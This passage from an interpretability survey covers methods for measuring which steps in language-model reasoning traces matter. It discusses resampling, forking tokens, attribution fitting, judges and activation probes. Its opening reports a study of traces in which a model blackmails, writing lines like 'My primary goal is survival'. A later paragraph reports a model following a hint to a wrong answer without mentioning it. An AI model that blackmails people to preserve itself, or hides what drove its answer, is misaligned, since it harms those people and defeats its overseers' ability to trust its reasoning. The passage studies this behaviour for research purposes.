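The earlier formula gave all kinds of sentences in the blackmail traces about the same importance, but sentences that plan the blackmail scored higher with this one. Statements like "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the decision. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements don't drive the blackmail, but acknowledge that they analyzed only text, so the model might have such a motive without writing it down.

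Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose traces where it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. As they copied more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often with the hint than without it.

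### The cost of resampling, and the choice of unit

Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a trace with 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens generates roughly 30 million tokens, if the average continuation is half as long as the trace. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the amount of computation it requires.

Resampling at every token takes even more compute. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced this approach to look for forking tokens, which are single tokens that lead to very different text if the model samples them. At each position, researchers try every reasonably likely next token, sample several continuations from it and record the final answers.

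In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to do this for 100 questions on two 8-billion-parameter models. For the model that writes long reasoning, they worked sentence by sentence. With hundreds of samples per position, most of the fluctuation disappeared. The distribution of answers barely changed for long stretches, then shifted suddenly at a few forks, so small jumps in analyses with fewer samples are often noise.

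They use this pattern to save samples by detecting the sudden changes and averaging neighbouring positions between them. When they tested every fourth token, five samples with this smoothing were about as accurate as 25 without it. But smoothing slightly worsened the estimates near the largest forks, which are often what researchers want to find. Testing only every sixteenth token mostly missed the forks.

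Scoring sentences is a compromise between these fine measurements and scoring paragraphs, which often combine several steps. But a sentence-level score can't show whether the whole idea mattered or just one word. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the units, which can include parts of the question.

Their method, AttriCoT, generates no new text. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model once over the remaining text and records how the probability of each later unit changes. It then fits

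log P(unit t) ≈ γₜ + Σ βₛₜ · [unit s is present]

where γₜ is a constant, the sum runs over all earlier units, and βₛₜ is the influence of unit s on unit t. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. Blocking attention needs about as many, so the saving is over resampling.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method by removing the units that each method ranked highest and measuring how much less likely the later text became. AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 per cent higher on school mathematics, depending on the model, and about the same on logic puzzles. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT is fitted to predict the same change in probability that the test measures. AttriCoT explains why the model wrote this particular text, but not what it would have written otherwise.

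### Reading importance from the text

Having another language model read the trace and pick out the important steps would take much less computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is difficult. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that the problem setup might contain an error, which didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong, and that chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

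They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

In the smallest model Du and colleagues tested, with its long reasoning switched off, only about 2 per cent of steps changed this probability by clearly more than 10 percentage points. Even the best off-the-shelf judge was poor at finding them. They then fine-tuned models for the task and looked at the 0.5 per cent of steps these models rated highest. Of those steps, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in traces with a wrong answer, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent in traces with a right answer. This may be partly because the decisive step in a wrong trace is often the statement of the answer, which is easy to spot.

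Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, had more success with hidden states. They counted a step as important if the model could not reach the correct answer without it. Probes on the hidden states distinguished important from removable steps at least 80 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, managed at most 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

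Probes worked about as well on the hidden states of a second model that had only read the first model's text. So the information must be recoverable from the text, even if a judge that reads it can't report it.

### Redundant steps and the final answer

In the same study, Nikankin and colleagues also measured how redundant traces are. They cut each trace where it first became sufficient for the right answer, then removed as many steps as they could. When they used the model's gradients to decide what to remove first, 18 to 31 per cent of the steps remained. Removing steps in random order left only slightly more, 22 to 33 per cent. Many different small sets of steps may therefore be enough, so a step that is important in one set may be unnecessary in another.

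Resampling can similarly miss steps that the answer depends on. If a model always evaluates part of a logical formula correctly, the sentence that does so has no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Du and colleagues accept this result because they want to know where the outcome was still undecided. But someone checking whether a proof is sound needs to identify the steps it depends on, including predictable ones.

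Du and colleagues also object to using the KL divergence to measure importance. It doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards or away from its answer, and shifts in probability among other answers can inflate it.

If each continuation has a token limit, accuracy can also jump because the remaining work now fits within it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested for this with two small models on 89 problems by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 problem-model pairs showed a large advantage from the written reasoning that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens could not match. But 84 of the pairs were classed as unsolved and 43 were solved almost from the first token, so most offered little chance of finding a breakthrough.

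The token limit probably doesn't explain sentence 13 in the binary problem. The remaining work had been shrinking since the start of the trace, but accuracy fell until the model changed its approach.
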